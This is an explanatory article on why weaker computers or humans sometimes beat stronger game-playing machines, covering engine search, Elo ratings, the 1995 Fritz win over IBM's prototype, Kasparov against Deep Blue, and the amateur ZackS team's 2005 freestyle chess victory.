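# When weaker computers or humans beat stronger machines: the contests and what they show

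## How strength is measured and what counts as an upset

Computers have beaten the best human players at chess, checkers and Go. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of Go, an East Asian game in which two sides surround territory and capture each other's stones. Machines of this class still lose some contests that they are expected to win. They have lost to personal computers, amateurs, people working with computers, and far smaller programs. A win counts as an upset if the winning side was weaker by rating, hardware, size or cost.

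Those four measures often give different results, and none is the same as playing strength. Judging an upset takes some knowledge of how a game program picks its moves and what a rating predicts and leaves out.

### How a game program chooses a move

An engine is a program that chooses moves in a board game. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game programs, splits the classical chess engine into two parts, search and an evaluation function. Search goes through the possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. Chess has about 10^47 positions, so no machine can follow every line to the end of the game. The engine stops at some depth, and the evaluation function gives the position reached a single score. The score is a weighted sum of features such as the pieces each side has left, how freely they can move, king safety and control of the centre.

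The engine then works backwards from those numbers, choosing the highest value on its own turns and assuming the opponent will choose the lowest on theirs. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

Most of that work is unnecessary. In a small example of Plaat's, an engine has two moves to choose from. After the first, the opponent has two replies, worth 3 and 6 to the engine, and will pick the 3. After the second, the first reply the engine examines is worth 2. The engine can drop the second move without examining other replies, because the opponent can hold it to 2 there and the first move guarantees 3. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the answer. With ten moves in every position and a depth of six half-moves (a half-move is one move by one side), minimax has to evaluate a million end positions. At best, alpha-beta evaluates 1,999, about twice the square root of a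 million. The best case requires the engine to look at the strongest move first, which, according to Plaat, good programs do in more than 90% of positions.

Extra hardware therefore helps less than its speed suggests, and a better algorithm can sometimes make up for a much slower machine. In the ten-move tree, a machine a hundred times faster searches two half-moves deeper without pruning and four half-moves deeper with perfect pruning. Going from no pruning to perfect pruning doubles the depth on the same machine.

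The depth limit also causes engines to make mistakes when the decisive event lies beyond the depth they search, which Hans Berliner named the horizon effect in 1973. Suppose an engine searches six half-moves ahead and finds that it loses its queen on the sixth. If it can sacrifice a rook first, the loss of the queen moves to the eighth half-move, beyond the search. This scores better than losing the queen, so the engine gives up the rook and then loses the queen as well. The usual remedy, called quiescence search, is to keep searching past the limit while captures or checks are pending. It handles a queen left open to capture but helps much less against a slow plan that takes twenty moves to succeed, and human players learned to aim for such plans against computers.

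A newer kind of engine learns to judge positions through self-play, which means training on games against copies of itself. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Instead of a hand-written evaluation, AlphaZero uses a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. The engine uses these outputs to guide a selective tree search, unlike the exhaustive search of alpha-beta. Each pass through the tree favours moves that the network rates as probable, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that the search has not tried often. After many passes, the engine chooses its move based on how often the search has visited each one. Training starts from random play. After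 each game, training adjusts the network to bring its estimate closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices.

Positions examined per second is a poor measure of strength when two engines are of different kinds. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a classical engine that had won the 2016 computer championship, examined 70 million, almost 900 times as many. AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games, drew 72 and lost none. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips for neural networks and spent far more computation on each position. Counting positions works better within one kind of engine. People who use Go engines call the number of positions an engine examines before a move its visits, and a given engine plays better with more visits.

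### What a rating predicts

The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, which bears the name of the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. From the ratings R of two players it gives the expected score E of one of them, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player)/400))

A player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. A player who is 100 points ahead has an expected score of 64%, one who is 200 points ahead 76%, and one who is 400 points ahead 91%. After a game, the player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is a constant, typically 16 for masters and 32 for weaker players. With K at 32, a player who beats someone 400 points stronger gains 29 points, while the favourite would have gained 3 for winning.

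One of the two amateurs who won a 2005 chess tournament open to computer-assisted players had a rating of 1685. A grandmaster might have 2600. The gap is 915 points, so the amateur's expected score without a computer is 1/(1 + 10^2.2875), or about 0.5%. That is about one point in two hundred games, from either one win or two draws. The figure is rough, because weak players do somewhat better against strong ones than Elo's original model predicts. Even so, nobody should expect this amateur to win a tournament against grandmasters by chess skill alone.

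A weaker player can win one game by luck, but a long run of wins needs another explanation. If a player is rated 400 points below the opponent and draws are ignored, the chance of winning each game is 1/11. Over 15 games, the chance of at least one win is 76%, but the chance of exactly 14 wins is 15 × (1/11)^14 × (10/11), or about 4 in 10^14. A human amateur did win 14 of 15 games against a superhuman Go program. Either the rating gap did not apply to this pairing, or the games were not independent trials. Games against machines are often not independent, because a program that falls for a trick once may fall for it every time. In that case, fifteen games give little more information than one.

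The formula can also convert a match score into a rating difference. AlphaZero went undefeated in 100 games, but its 28 wins and 72 draws make 64 points, which corresponds to a lead of only about 100 rating points.

A rating measures a player's strength relative to the other players in the same pool. An engine's rating of 3,000 from games against other engines and a human's rating of 2,800 from human tournaments are not on the same scale unless enough games connect the two pools.

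### When one rating misleads

Elo's formula assumes that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Suppose three programs beat each other in a circle, each winning 90 games of 100 against the next and losing 90 of 100 to the one before. Every program has won 100 of its 200 games. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted total equals its actual total. All three programs therefore get the same rating, and the formula predicts 50% for pairings in which the true figure is 90% or 10%.

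Elo's predictions get worse when the field contains many copies of one player. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, and ten copies of B enter instead of one. A now has ten opponents that it usually beats, and C has ten that it usually loses to, so A ends up rated about 515 points above C. Elo then gives C an expected score of 5% against A, but C still wins 90% of their games, and by the ratings each win is a huge upset. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, show that copies distort predictions even without a circle. In their example, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%, but with ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts only 63% for A against C.

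Real programs can beat each other in a circle. Using results from the development of AlphaGo, Balduzzi and colleagues examined three programs: a version of AlphaGo that relied on a network for judging positions, a version that relied on a network for proposing moves, and an older program called Zen. The position-judging version won 70% of its games against the move-proposing version, the move-proposing version won all of its games against Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the position-judging version. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs predicted the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings.

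Researchers consider chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) mostly free of circles and the video game StarCraft II prone to them, according to *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022). But Lanctot and colleagues point to studies that found circles among Go programs and in the records of human chess players. In chess, a large rating gap is still good evidence about who will win, but it is weaker evidence when the two sides have never met and one has prepared for the other.

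### Average strength and worst-case strength

A rating averages over the opponents a player happens to have met. Game theorists also use exploitability, which measures how a fixed strategy does against the opponent best able to beat it. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, exploitability is the gap between the strategy's result against that opponent and the value that perfect play guarantees. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always shows rock loses every time to someone who always shows paper, but breaks even on average against someone who chooses at random, so a record against random players would not reveal the flaw.

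Nobody can compute a program's exact exploitability in chess or Go, because that would mean going through the whole game. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, proposed a substitute: freeze the program under test and train a second program to beat it. The second program learns an adversarial policy, a way of playing that is meant to beat one particular opponent, not to play well in general. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since the best opponent beats both every time, even though the first is plainly the better player. They therefore suggest looking at how much training it takes to find the exploit.

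A program's average strength can be far higher than its worst-case strength. KataGo, the strongest Go engine whose code is public, plays above human level. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that an adversarial policy won 973 of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspect that self-play causes this weakness. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and judgment has little reason to explore lines that neither side would choose, and mistakes that both sides share go unpunished. Self-play is their leading candidate, not an established cause, and they reached it partly by elimination, after engines with a different network design showed the same weakness.

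### Five causes

Upsets have at least five distinct causes:

- Better software or preparation on weaker hardware: the side with the slower machine searches more cleverly, evaluates better or has studied its opponent.
- An exploited blind spot: the opponent steers the game into a kind of position that the stronger program misjudges.
- An assisted team: one or more humans choose the moves or answers with the help of machines, so the "weaker" human brings an engine along.
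- A machine used outside its purpose: somebody enters a system in a contest for which nobody built it, such as a text generator in a chess game.
- A handicap: the weaker side gets a head start, for instance extra stones in Go or a missing enemy piece in chess.

Several causes can contribute to one result. An assisted team may also be better prepared, and a head start may keep the game going long enough for a blind spot to affect the outcome. An exploited blind spot is a fault in how the machine plays and may remain when the machine gets faster, whereas a win with a handicap mostly reflects the size of the handicap.

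### What to check in a report of an upset

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) is part of a literature on the fairness of matches between humans and machines. The first thing to look for in any report of a match is the total number of games played, including those left out of the headline. A video of one win means little if the challenger had already lost forty unrecorded games.

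Results also depend on the time limit, because an engine can search deeper with more time. An engine that loses at one second a move may win at one minute. AlphaZero and Stockfish played at one minute a move, while Plaat gives three minutes as the average in typical chess tournaments.

Naming the machine is not enough to describe a program's compute. Silver and colleagues state that Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already searched. Plaat estimates that a program searching 100,000 positions a second would need 1.8 gigabytes to store a three-minute search. Stockfish searched 700 times as fast for a third of the time, so its memory could hold only a small fraction of the positions it had searched. The match does not show whether this lost Stockfish many points, but nobody could raise the question without knowing the memory size.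 For Go engines, the equivalent detail is the number of visits, because some exploits that work at a few hundred visits fail at many thousands.

The machine's operator also matters, because they may have chosen the settings, supplied the opening moves, or had the right to overrule the engine. The challenger may have had a copy of the program to practise against for weeks, which is a large advantage against an opponent that does not change.

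The scoring rule can decide who wins. Timbers and colleagues found an exploit that beat their own AlphaZero-style Go program, and it worked because the computer's rules counted stones that human players would have agreed were dead and removed. Under the human convention, the program would have won those games.

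## Personal computers and grandmasters against chess machines, 1985–1997

On 6 June 1985 Garry Kasparov, then 22 and preparing to play for the world title, played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg and won every game. *Kasparov and thirty years of computer chess* (Friedel, 2015) describes the machines as among the strongest of the day. The four leading manufacturers had sent their top models. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov recalls walking from one machine to the next for more than five hours.

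Many people in the field expected faster search to close this gap. At Carnegie Mellon University, a group around the student Feng-hsiung Hsu built a chip that generated chess moves. Of the machines that followed, ChipTest searched 500,000 positions a second and Deep Thought searched 700,000 (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, *Deep Blue*, 2001). In 1988 Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, and IBM hired the group the next year. Kasparov beat Deep Thought 2–0 in October 1989, but he too predicted that machines would beat strong grandmasters within two or three years (*Chess Champ Mates Computer*, The Harvard Crimson, 1989). Over the following years the fastest machines lost to both grandmasters and personal computers, for different reasons.

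### Fritz in Munich, May 1994

Fritz was a Dutch program that the German company ChessBase sold for personal computers. In May 1994 the chip maker Intel held a blitz tournament in Munich, with five minutes per player per game. Intel entered Fritz on a PC with its new 90 MHz Pentium processor. The other 17 players were grandmasters with an average rating of 2625. Fritz beat nine of them, including Kasparov, Viswanathan Anand and Vladimir Kramnik, and tied with Kasparov for first place. ChessBase (2021) puts Fritz's performance rating at over 2800.

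Kasparov spent the half-hour break before the playoff thinking about how to play against the program. He missed a win in the first game and drew it, then won three games and drew one. Hartston (1994), in *Chess*, gives the final score as 4–1.

Blitz suits computers because a human with a few seconds per move overlooks things that even a shallow search finds. But computers were closing the gap at slower speeds too. Later in 1994 another PC program, Chess Genius, beat Kasparov in a two-game match at 25 minutes a side. Kasparov won a rematch 1½–½ in May 1995.

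### Fritz against the Deep Blue Prototype, May 1995

The 8th World Computer Chess Championship was held at the Chinese University of Hong Kong from 25 to 30 May 1995. (ChessBase's history of Fritz misdates it to May 1996.) Its 24 entrants played five rounds under the Swiss system, which pairs players with similar scores in each round. Quah (1995) reports in *When computers play chess* that fourteen programs, including Fritz, ran on 90 MHz Pentium PCs, while the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Star Socrates ran on an Intel Paragon supercomputer with 1,824 nodes. The Paragon was about 50 feet long and weighed about 30,000 pounds, according to ICGA's *Star Socrates*.

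The favourite was IBM's Deep Blue Prototype, also known as Deep Thought 2, which played by remote connection from the United States. ICGA's *Deep Thought (Chess)* describes it as a workstation with 14 chess processors that together examined 3 to 5 million positions a second. The workstation searched the first moves of each line and searched the most forcing lines more deeply. The chess processors searched the last four half-moves.

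Comparing positions per second overstates the machine's lead over Fritz, because Fritz used a shortcut called null-move search. The engine tries letting one side move twice in a row. If even the extra move does not produce a good score, the first move carried no threat and the engine stops examining it. Frans Morsch, one of Fritz's programmers, claimed that this made the program ten times as fast but caused a few oversights. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu had considered such pruning for their chips but left it out because they found the early research unconvincing.

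Before the last round the prototype had 3½ points from four games and Fritz had 3, so a draw would have put Fritz out of the running. Fritz played Black and chose a sharp line of the Sicilian Defence.

Black usually puts a bishop on g7 before advancing a pawn from f5 to f4, but Fritz advanced the pawn first, on move 12. Hsu (1995), in *Deep Blue vs Kasparov, and some thoughts on 8th WCCC*, writes that IBM's database of games contained this order, with the verdict that White should play g3 or c3 instead of castling. But the prototype was using a software-generated opening book, a store of prepared moves that an engine plays without searching, and the book ended immediately after Black's pawn move. The prototype had to search for a reply, and it castled. Since Black's bishop was not on g7, the g-file was open for an attack, and Fritz immediately moved its rook to g8.

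Neither program handled the next moves well. In the forum thread *The blunders in 1995 chess programs, Deep Blue vs fritz*, kgburcham later checked them with Houdini, a much stronger PC engine. On move 14 the prototype moved its king to h1, and Fritz missed the reply 14...Bg4, which would have given it an advantage of more than three pawns by Houdini's estimate. Two moves later, the best move, 16.f3, would have left White only about half a pawn worse. The prototype played 16.c4 instead, and Houdini's estimate rose to about six pawns in Black's favour.

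The game went on 16...Qh4 17.g3 Qh3 18.Qd2 f3, threatening mate on g2. White defended with 19.Rg1, but 19...Rh6 threatened mate on h2, and White had to give up its queen for the rook. The game ended on move 39.

According to Hsu, the prototype had found 16.g3, but the telephone line dropped at that moment, and after the restart the machine had too little time to find it again. He thought Fritz could not have won against 16.g3. Evaluations by later engines make this less certain, with Houdini putting White more than a pawn behind after the move and Stockfish almost two.

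Hsu also describes a hardware fault that kept the chess processors from recognising a repeated position, which counts as a draw if it occurs three times. Castling had allowed Black at least a draw by repetition, and Hsu believed the machine would have played something else if it could have detected this.

Fritz and Star Socrates finished on 4 points out of 5, and the prototype on 3½, according to ICGA's *8th World Computer Chess Championship*. Fritz won the single playoff game and the title. The opening mattered there as well. Grandmaster Robert Byrne told Hsu that an unprepared White is likely to get into deep trouble in the old line Fritz chose.

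### What five rounds can prove

The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *World Computer Chess Championship Held in Hong Kong for the First Time* (1995) concluded that chess knowledge is perhaps more important than computing power. Fritz's game against IBM's prototype only weakly supports this. The most important knowledge was in the opening book, which a human had prepared. A forum user who says he compiled Fritz's book by hand regards the hole in IBM's book as bad preparation. After the programs left their opening books, both made large mistakes.

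Across the full table, better hardware still helped on average, although it did not decide who came first. The five entrants on supercomputers, other massively parallel machines or special chess hardware all finished in the top ten and averaged 3.4 points. The 14 programs on Pentium PCs averaged 2.3 points, and nine of them finished in the bottom fourteen.

Five games are also far too few to find the best of 24 programs. If all 24 had been equally strong and no game had ended in a draw, each would have had a 6 in 32 chance of scoring at least 4 points. On average, four or five would have done so by luck. In the event itself, which had many draws, two did. Hsu put the prototype's chance of winning the title at about 50% before the event and 90% before the last round, partly because it had beaten Fritz heavily in test games. He was judging his own losing machine, but the result doesn't contradict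 his estimates. The programmers complained about the format during the event and asked for seven rounds in future.

However, a single game revealed a gap in the opening book and a missing feature in the chips. Hsu wrote afterwards that the team would take book preparation far more seriously.

### How grandmasters beat faster machines

Grandmasters could not out-calculate these machines, so they looked for positions in which calculation helped little. *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) lists the weaknesses the grandmasters found. Closed positions, where locked pawns keep the pieces apart, require players to arrange their pieces many moves before anything happens. In quiet positions, programs often made aggressive moves that weakened their own side. Programs also counted a piece at close to full value even when the opponent's pawns had permanently shut it in. An unusual opening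 move could take a program out of its stored opening moves early.

Darryl Johansen, an Australian master, used the first of these against Deep Thought in Sydney in 1991. He locked the centre with a pawn on move 7. Black's only active plan was to advance a pawn to f5, but the benefit lay too far ahead for Deep Thought's search to reach. Deep Thought made waiting moves while Johansen built an attack on the other side of the board, and it lost in 37 moves.

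David Bronstein, who had once played for the world championship, preferred complicated positions. He gave up a pawn to encourage the program to overreach and then attacked its king. He scored 11½ out of 12 in the 1992 and 1993 Aegon tournaments, annual events in The Hague in which humans played only computers. In 1995 Susan Polgar followed the standard advice of the time for playing computers and simplified into an endgame against the PC program MChess Pro, but she lost.

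The humans' advantage shrank over these years, though not every year. In the Harvard Cup, where American grandmasters played computers at 25 minutes a side, the computers scored 16% of the points in 1989, with Deep Thought on the team. A team of mostly ordinary PC programs scored 39% in 1994, and the computers scored 35% in 1995, the last time the event was held. At Aegon, the computers finished ahead of the humans for the first time in 1993. Both series moved in the same direction, although Müller and Schaeffer warn that the Aegon line-ups changed too much from year to year for a strict comparison.

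### Kasparov against Deep Blue, 1996

In February 1996 Kasparov played six games in Philadelphia against the finished Deep Blue, which had 216 new chess chips and examined 50 to 100 million positions a second. He lost the first game. Popyack (1996), who watched from the playing room, reports in *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE* that Kasparov advanced an exposed pawn in that game as a bluff, which is useless against a program that calculates the consequences. Popyack advised working out how far Deep Blue searched and setting a trap beyond that point. Kasparov won the second game, drew the next two and won the last two, winning the match 4–2.

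In the sixth game, Kasparov defeated so much search with a long plan. He was White and material was level. From move 20 he advanced his pawns on the left side of the board one step at a time: a3, b4, c5, b5, a4, a5 and, on move 30, b6. The last move attacked Deep Blue's bishop on c7, which retreated to b8, beside a rook on a8. White's pawns now guarded every square that either piece could reach, so neither could move without being lost. Both stayed there until the end. Material was still level, but Kasparov was in effect playing with an extra rook and bishop, and IBM's team resigned after his 43rd move.

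Those pawn moves spanned 20 half-moves from first to last. Even the faster Deep Blue of 1997 examined all moves to a depth of only about 12 half-moves in three minutes, according to Campbell and colleagues. It followed some lines much further, but mainly those with checks, captures and direct threats, and a slow pawn advance contains few of these. This is the horizon effect again, made worse by an evaluation that overvalued trapped pieces.

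### The 1997 rematch

The IBM team drew the same lesson from its defeats. In its design slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, the team warned that speed alone might not be enough, because grandmasters in serious matches learn a machine's weaknesses and exploit them. During preparations for the 1996 match, a smaller version of Deep Blue had lost 0–2 to Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster with an excellent record in the Harvard Cup, and IBM hired him as a consultant.

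For the rematch the team more than doubled the number of chips, to 480. But Campbell and colleagues considered the search good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluation function. It grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000, some of which addressed particular problems from the 1996 games and from test games against Benjamin. The new chips could also recognise repeated positions, which the prototype in Hong Kong could not. Since speed and knowledge improved together, nobody can say how much each contributed.

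Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in New York in May 1997, examining an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches. A one-point margin over six games is weak evidence that it was the stronger player. The conditions also favoured IBM, which had hundreds of Kasparov's games to study, while he had none of Deep Blue's recent ones. Kramnik, who became world champion in 2000, thinks Kasparov was still much stronger and lost his nerve. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, he describes going through the 1997 games with Fritz on a laptop while preparing for a match of his own. He had expected Deep Blue to be far ahead, but Fritz agreed with it nine times out of ten when a move required deep calculation, and usually chose a slightly better move when positional judgment was needed.

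### Cheap machines overtake special hardware

Kasparov asked for another match, but IBM refused and retired Deep Blue. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, suggested that a single improved chess chip, searching 30 million positions a second, might let a desktop PC defeat the world champion. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, then world champion, on a PC with two ordinary Intel processors and no chess chip. It examined 8 million positions a second, about a sixteenth of Deep Blue's average in 1997.

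Chess chips were hard to change, and their extra speed could not make up for this for long. Designers fixed the evaluation features in the silicon, so adding one later required either a new chip or a slow, awkward patch in software. The first Deep Blue chip took three years to design. A PC programmer could change the evaluation in an afternoon, test it the same night, and run it on a faster processor the following year. Special hardware had one more success with Hydra, which beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½ in 2005. Hydra also won the annual computer tournament in Paderborn in 2004 and early 2005, but Rybka, a program for ordinary PCs, won the next two, and chess machines with custom chips never regained the lead.

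The PC that won in Hong Kong in 1995 needed a better opening book and some luck to beat specialized hardware. Ten years later, PC programs were stronger than such hardware.

### The last human wins

Humans had relied on weaknesses in how programs judged positions. They stopped winning as programmers removed those weaknesses one after another and the programs searched deeper. For a few years the two sides were close in strength. Kramnik drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002, after practising for months against a copy of the program. Kasparov drew two matches against PC programs in 2003.

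In November 2005 three former world champions lost 8–4 in Bilbao to Hydra, Junior and Fritz. Ruslan Ponomariov's win over Fritz on 21 November is the last known human win against a leading engine under normal tournament conditions. In the 2006 match Kramnik lost two games, drew four and won none, although he had again practised with the program beforehand. He aimed for the old kind of anti-computer position in the first five games, and overlooked a mate in one in the second.

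Kramnik's 2006 match was the last major one between a human and an engine on even terms. In his view, humans had no chance by about 2010. Grandmasters who played engines after that match usually received a head start, such as an extra pawn.

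## Two amateurs with three PCs win the 2005 freestyle chess tournament

In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match in which each player had a PC with a chess program of his choice and a database of a few million games. Kasparov called the format Advanced Chess. They drew 3–3, a month after Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess.

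Kasparov attributed this to the programs, which warned both players of tactical blunders. He thought his advantage in calculation therefore no longer counted, and the games depended on planning and new opening ideas. Ten games are too few to measure the effect, but if an engine does most of the calculating for both sides, a rating gap between the humans should matter much less than the Elo formula predicts. A tournament in 2005 tested this much more severely.

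### The rules and the field

The PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament took place on the chess server Playchess.com in May and June 2005. The PAL group of Abu Dhabi sponsored it, and CSS stands for the German magazine *Computerschach & Spiele*. In freestyle chess, players may get help from engines, databases and other people during the game. Entrants could play alone or in a team and consult books, club mates or grandmasters, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

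Untitled players had to start in a qualifier on 28 May, which drew 48 participants from 20 countries. The best of them joined grandmasters, international masters and leading computer teams in the main event a week later, where 43 entrants played eight rounds. Each side had 60 minutes for the game plus 15 seconds per move. Eight entrants then played a knockout of four-game matches at the same time limit, with $10,000 for the winner.

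Most people expected the winner to be Hydra, a chess machine that the sponsor was developing. Hydra used reprogrammable chips to search the last moves of each line, much as Deep Blue had used its chess chips. The PAL group entered two versions. Hydra Chimera, which had 16 processors and played without human involvement, scored 3½ out of 8. Hydra Scylla, which had 32 processors and a human who could intervene, scored 4. Neither reached the knockout, where the last places went to entrants with 5 points.

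The Hydra team said Scylla was running a new version, installed two days before the start and not fully tested. The team reported no such problem with Chimera.

The machines did not finish in order of speed. The only unaided computer to reach the quarter-finals was Dieb Fritz, a four-processor server that its owner normally used for design work. Running Deep Fritz 8, one of its commercial engines, it examined about 5 million positions a second, while Chimera examined about 40 million and Scylla 200 million.

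Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that a titled player with a computer was generally stronger than far better hardware without human help. Its example was Dieb Fritz's loss to the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who was using a lesser machine. On move 17 Dieb Fritz advanced a pawn, leaving two of its central pawns on the same colour squares as its remaining bishop, which they then blocked. Kosyrev exchanged pieces until he had a knight against this bad bishop, and won in 47 moves. The commentator wondered whether Kosyrev had foreseen the ending at move 17, but Kosyrev offered a draw on move 18, so he can hardly have been sure of winning it.

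Many titled players with engines also failed to reach the quarter-finals. One was Arno Nickel, a German grandmaster of correspondence chess, who missed the knockout stage although he drew with Hydra in 102 moves.

### The team called ZackS

The eighth quarter-finalist was an untitled entrant under the name ZackS. It had won the qualifier with 6 points out of 7 and the main event with 6½ out of 8, each time finishing a full point ahead of the field. In the knockout it beat the international master Jörg Blauert, then Kosyrev, and won the final 2½–1½ against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with a colleague rated over 2600. Spectators guessed that a grandmaster was behind the account, and some thought it was Kasparov. He denied it but pointed out that the rules would have allowed it, as ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports.

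ZackS turned out to be two club players from New Hampshire. Steven Cramton, 28, coached soccer and ran the snowboarding programme at a school, and had a US Chess Federation (USCF) rating of 1685. Zackary Stephen, 24, was a database administrator with a master's degree in statistics. His USCF rating was 1381 by the team's own account, and 1398 or 1389 in other reports.

Everything known about their method comes from their own account, ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). The two men write that they had no help from titled players or anyone else. They played over the internet, so outsiders can check the moves but not who chose them.

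Their equipment was ordinary, and some of it was borrowed from family:

| Computer | Memory | Usual engine | Endgame tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP with a 64-bit AMD 3200+ processor | 384 MB | Fritz 8 or Junior 7 | all endings with up to five pieces, some with six |
| Dell with a 2.8 GHz Pentium | 512 MB | Shredder 8 | all endings with up to five pieces |
| Dell with a 1.6 GHz Pentium | 256 MB | Junior 7 | none |

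An endgame table lists the correct result of every position with a given small number of pieces, so an engine that reaches such a position no longer has to search. The two amateurs ran older versions of their engines, even though Shredder 9 and Junior 9 were already in use. The Hydra team had entered a copy of Shredder 9 for fun.

For each move, Cramton and Stephen first listed candidate moves, usually three or fewer. Some came from their experience of similar positions, and others were moves the engines agreed on. They then divided the list, and each examined different lines on his own machines. When one found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared engine evaluations of it, mainly from Shredder 8 and Fritz 8.

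The two amateurs considered their ability to get past the horizon effect one of their strengths. A person can do this with any engine by playing out a promising line on the screen and starting a new search from its final position. If the user plays ten half-moves down a line and the engine then searches 16 more, the search reaches 26 half-moves beyond the current game position. An engine playing alone has to divide its time among many lines, most of which a person would dismiss. The person has to choose the right line but can leave the calculation to the engine.

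The two men also said they knew how each engine judged particular kinds of position, and so when to distrust it. Stephen had played more than 10,000 games on Playchess in which engines chose the moves. He was a weak chess player, but he had a lot of practice at something very close to freestyle chess. A USCF rating doesn't measure that practice or knowledge of the engines.

One of their wins against Blauert seems to illustrate the method. On move 30, the spectators' engines all recommended that ZackS move a rook to e1. ZackS moved the other rook to g5, attacked for three moves, and then played the recommended move, which was much stronger by then. Blauert resigned two moves later. The account does not record what the team's own engines recommended, so the idea may have come from the players or from a program.

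The method worked less well in very complex positions, which Cramton and Stephen found hard to resolve in an hour. In the second game against Blauert, they could not clearly evaluate a pawn move, then chose a poor bishop move, and probably had a losing position at one point. In the third, they argued over how to continue, picked the wrong plan and lost a large advantage. They then changed their opening, won the fourth game and advanced.

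### The third game of the final

The team drew its first two games against Dobrov. Stephen's notes on the third show that the team did much of its work before the tournament.

In the first game, Dobrov had answered 1.e4 with the Najdorf, a line of the Sicilian Defence. This surprised his opponents, because he usually played other lines in his games in the ChessBase database. He had also used a move order against which they had found no advantage. They therefore switched to their second choice against the Najdorf, the Sozin, in which White puts a bishop on c4. Dobrov could not have known that Stephen had tested the Sozin in hundreds of engine games.

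The pair also planned the order of White's early moves. Stephen normally castled on move 7, but most of his analysis concerned the reply 7...b5, and he wanted Dobrov to play it without thinking. The pair thought that castling, which was less common, might make Dobrov stop and choose something else. They played the usual move first, retreating the bishop to b3, and Dobrov replied 7...b5.

By move 15 White had a bishop on h6 and a queen on g3, aimed at Black's king. Dobrov moved the king to h8, which freed his g-pawn to capture the bishop. The opening books listed the position as safe for Black, because White usually retreated the bishop to e3. ZackS instead played 16.f6, leaving the bishop to be captured.

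Stephen had found this move in a correspondence game played a few months earlier. After 16...gxh6 17.fxe7 Qxe7 the two sides had exchanged bishops and White was a pawn down, but the pawns in front of Black's king were broken. Because each move added 15 seconds, ZackS had more time on its clock than at the start of the game. Dobrov was down to about 54 minutes and had to work out the position himself.

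White first departed from Stephen's preparation on move 18. He had prepared 18.Qe3, but analysis during the game showed that 18.Qf4 would keep Black's rook off g8, where it might have become active. Two moves later the queen won back the pawn, and by move 22 White was a pawn ahead. Stephen thought Black might already be lost in practice by move 18, since none of the computers' suggestions repaired the weaknesses around the king and in the centre.

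On move 23, ZackS played Qe3, although almost every engine ranked h3 higher. Cramton and Stephen reasoned that Black's only sensible plan was to advance the central pawns, and that Qe3 would force him to put his queen on a worse square first. Dobrov moved his queen to c7, and ZackS played h3 on the next move.

This may be a good example of human judgment improving on a computer's first choice. Stephen gives the reasoning but doesn't analyze what would have happened after 23.h3, so it isn't clear that the choice was an improvement. White was already better by then, and the prepared move on move 16 did far more to decide the game.

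The humans' later plan was not clear-cut either. Between moves 26 and 29, ZackS opened the left side of the board when Fritz 8 rated Black's position slightly better. This later let White attack the central pawns from both sides, but Stephen admits he saw the benefit only in hindsight. After Black's 34th move, almost any engine could show that White was winning by force, and Dobrov resigned after White's 58th move. Dobrov needed to win the fourth game to level the match, but he got a slightly worse position and offered a draw.

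### Nickel against Hydra by correspondence

Nickel did better against Hydra in correspondence chess, where players send each other moves over weeks or months, than he did in the freestyle event. He could use engines and databases in these games. He began two games against Hydra Chimera in September 2004, with 20 days per side plus two days for every move, and won both. He drew a later game against the 32-processor version in December 2005. The Chessgames profile *Arno Nickel* gives the total as 2½–½.

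Nickel had White in the first game. In *Nickel - Hydra*, he describes slowly moving a knight from the left side of the board to the right, then advancing his f-pawn. Hydra pushed a pawn on the other side when, in his view, it should have challenged White's centre. After the queens came off, his knight stood on d4, where Black could not drive it away, and several of Hydra's moves did nothing useful. Hydra resigned on 29 March 2005.

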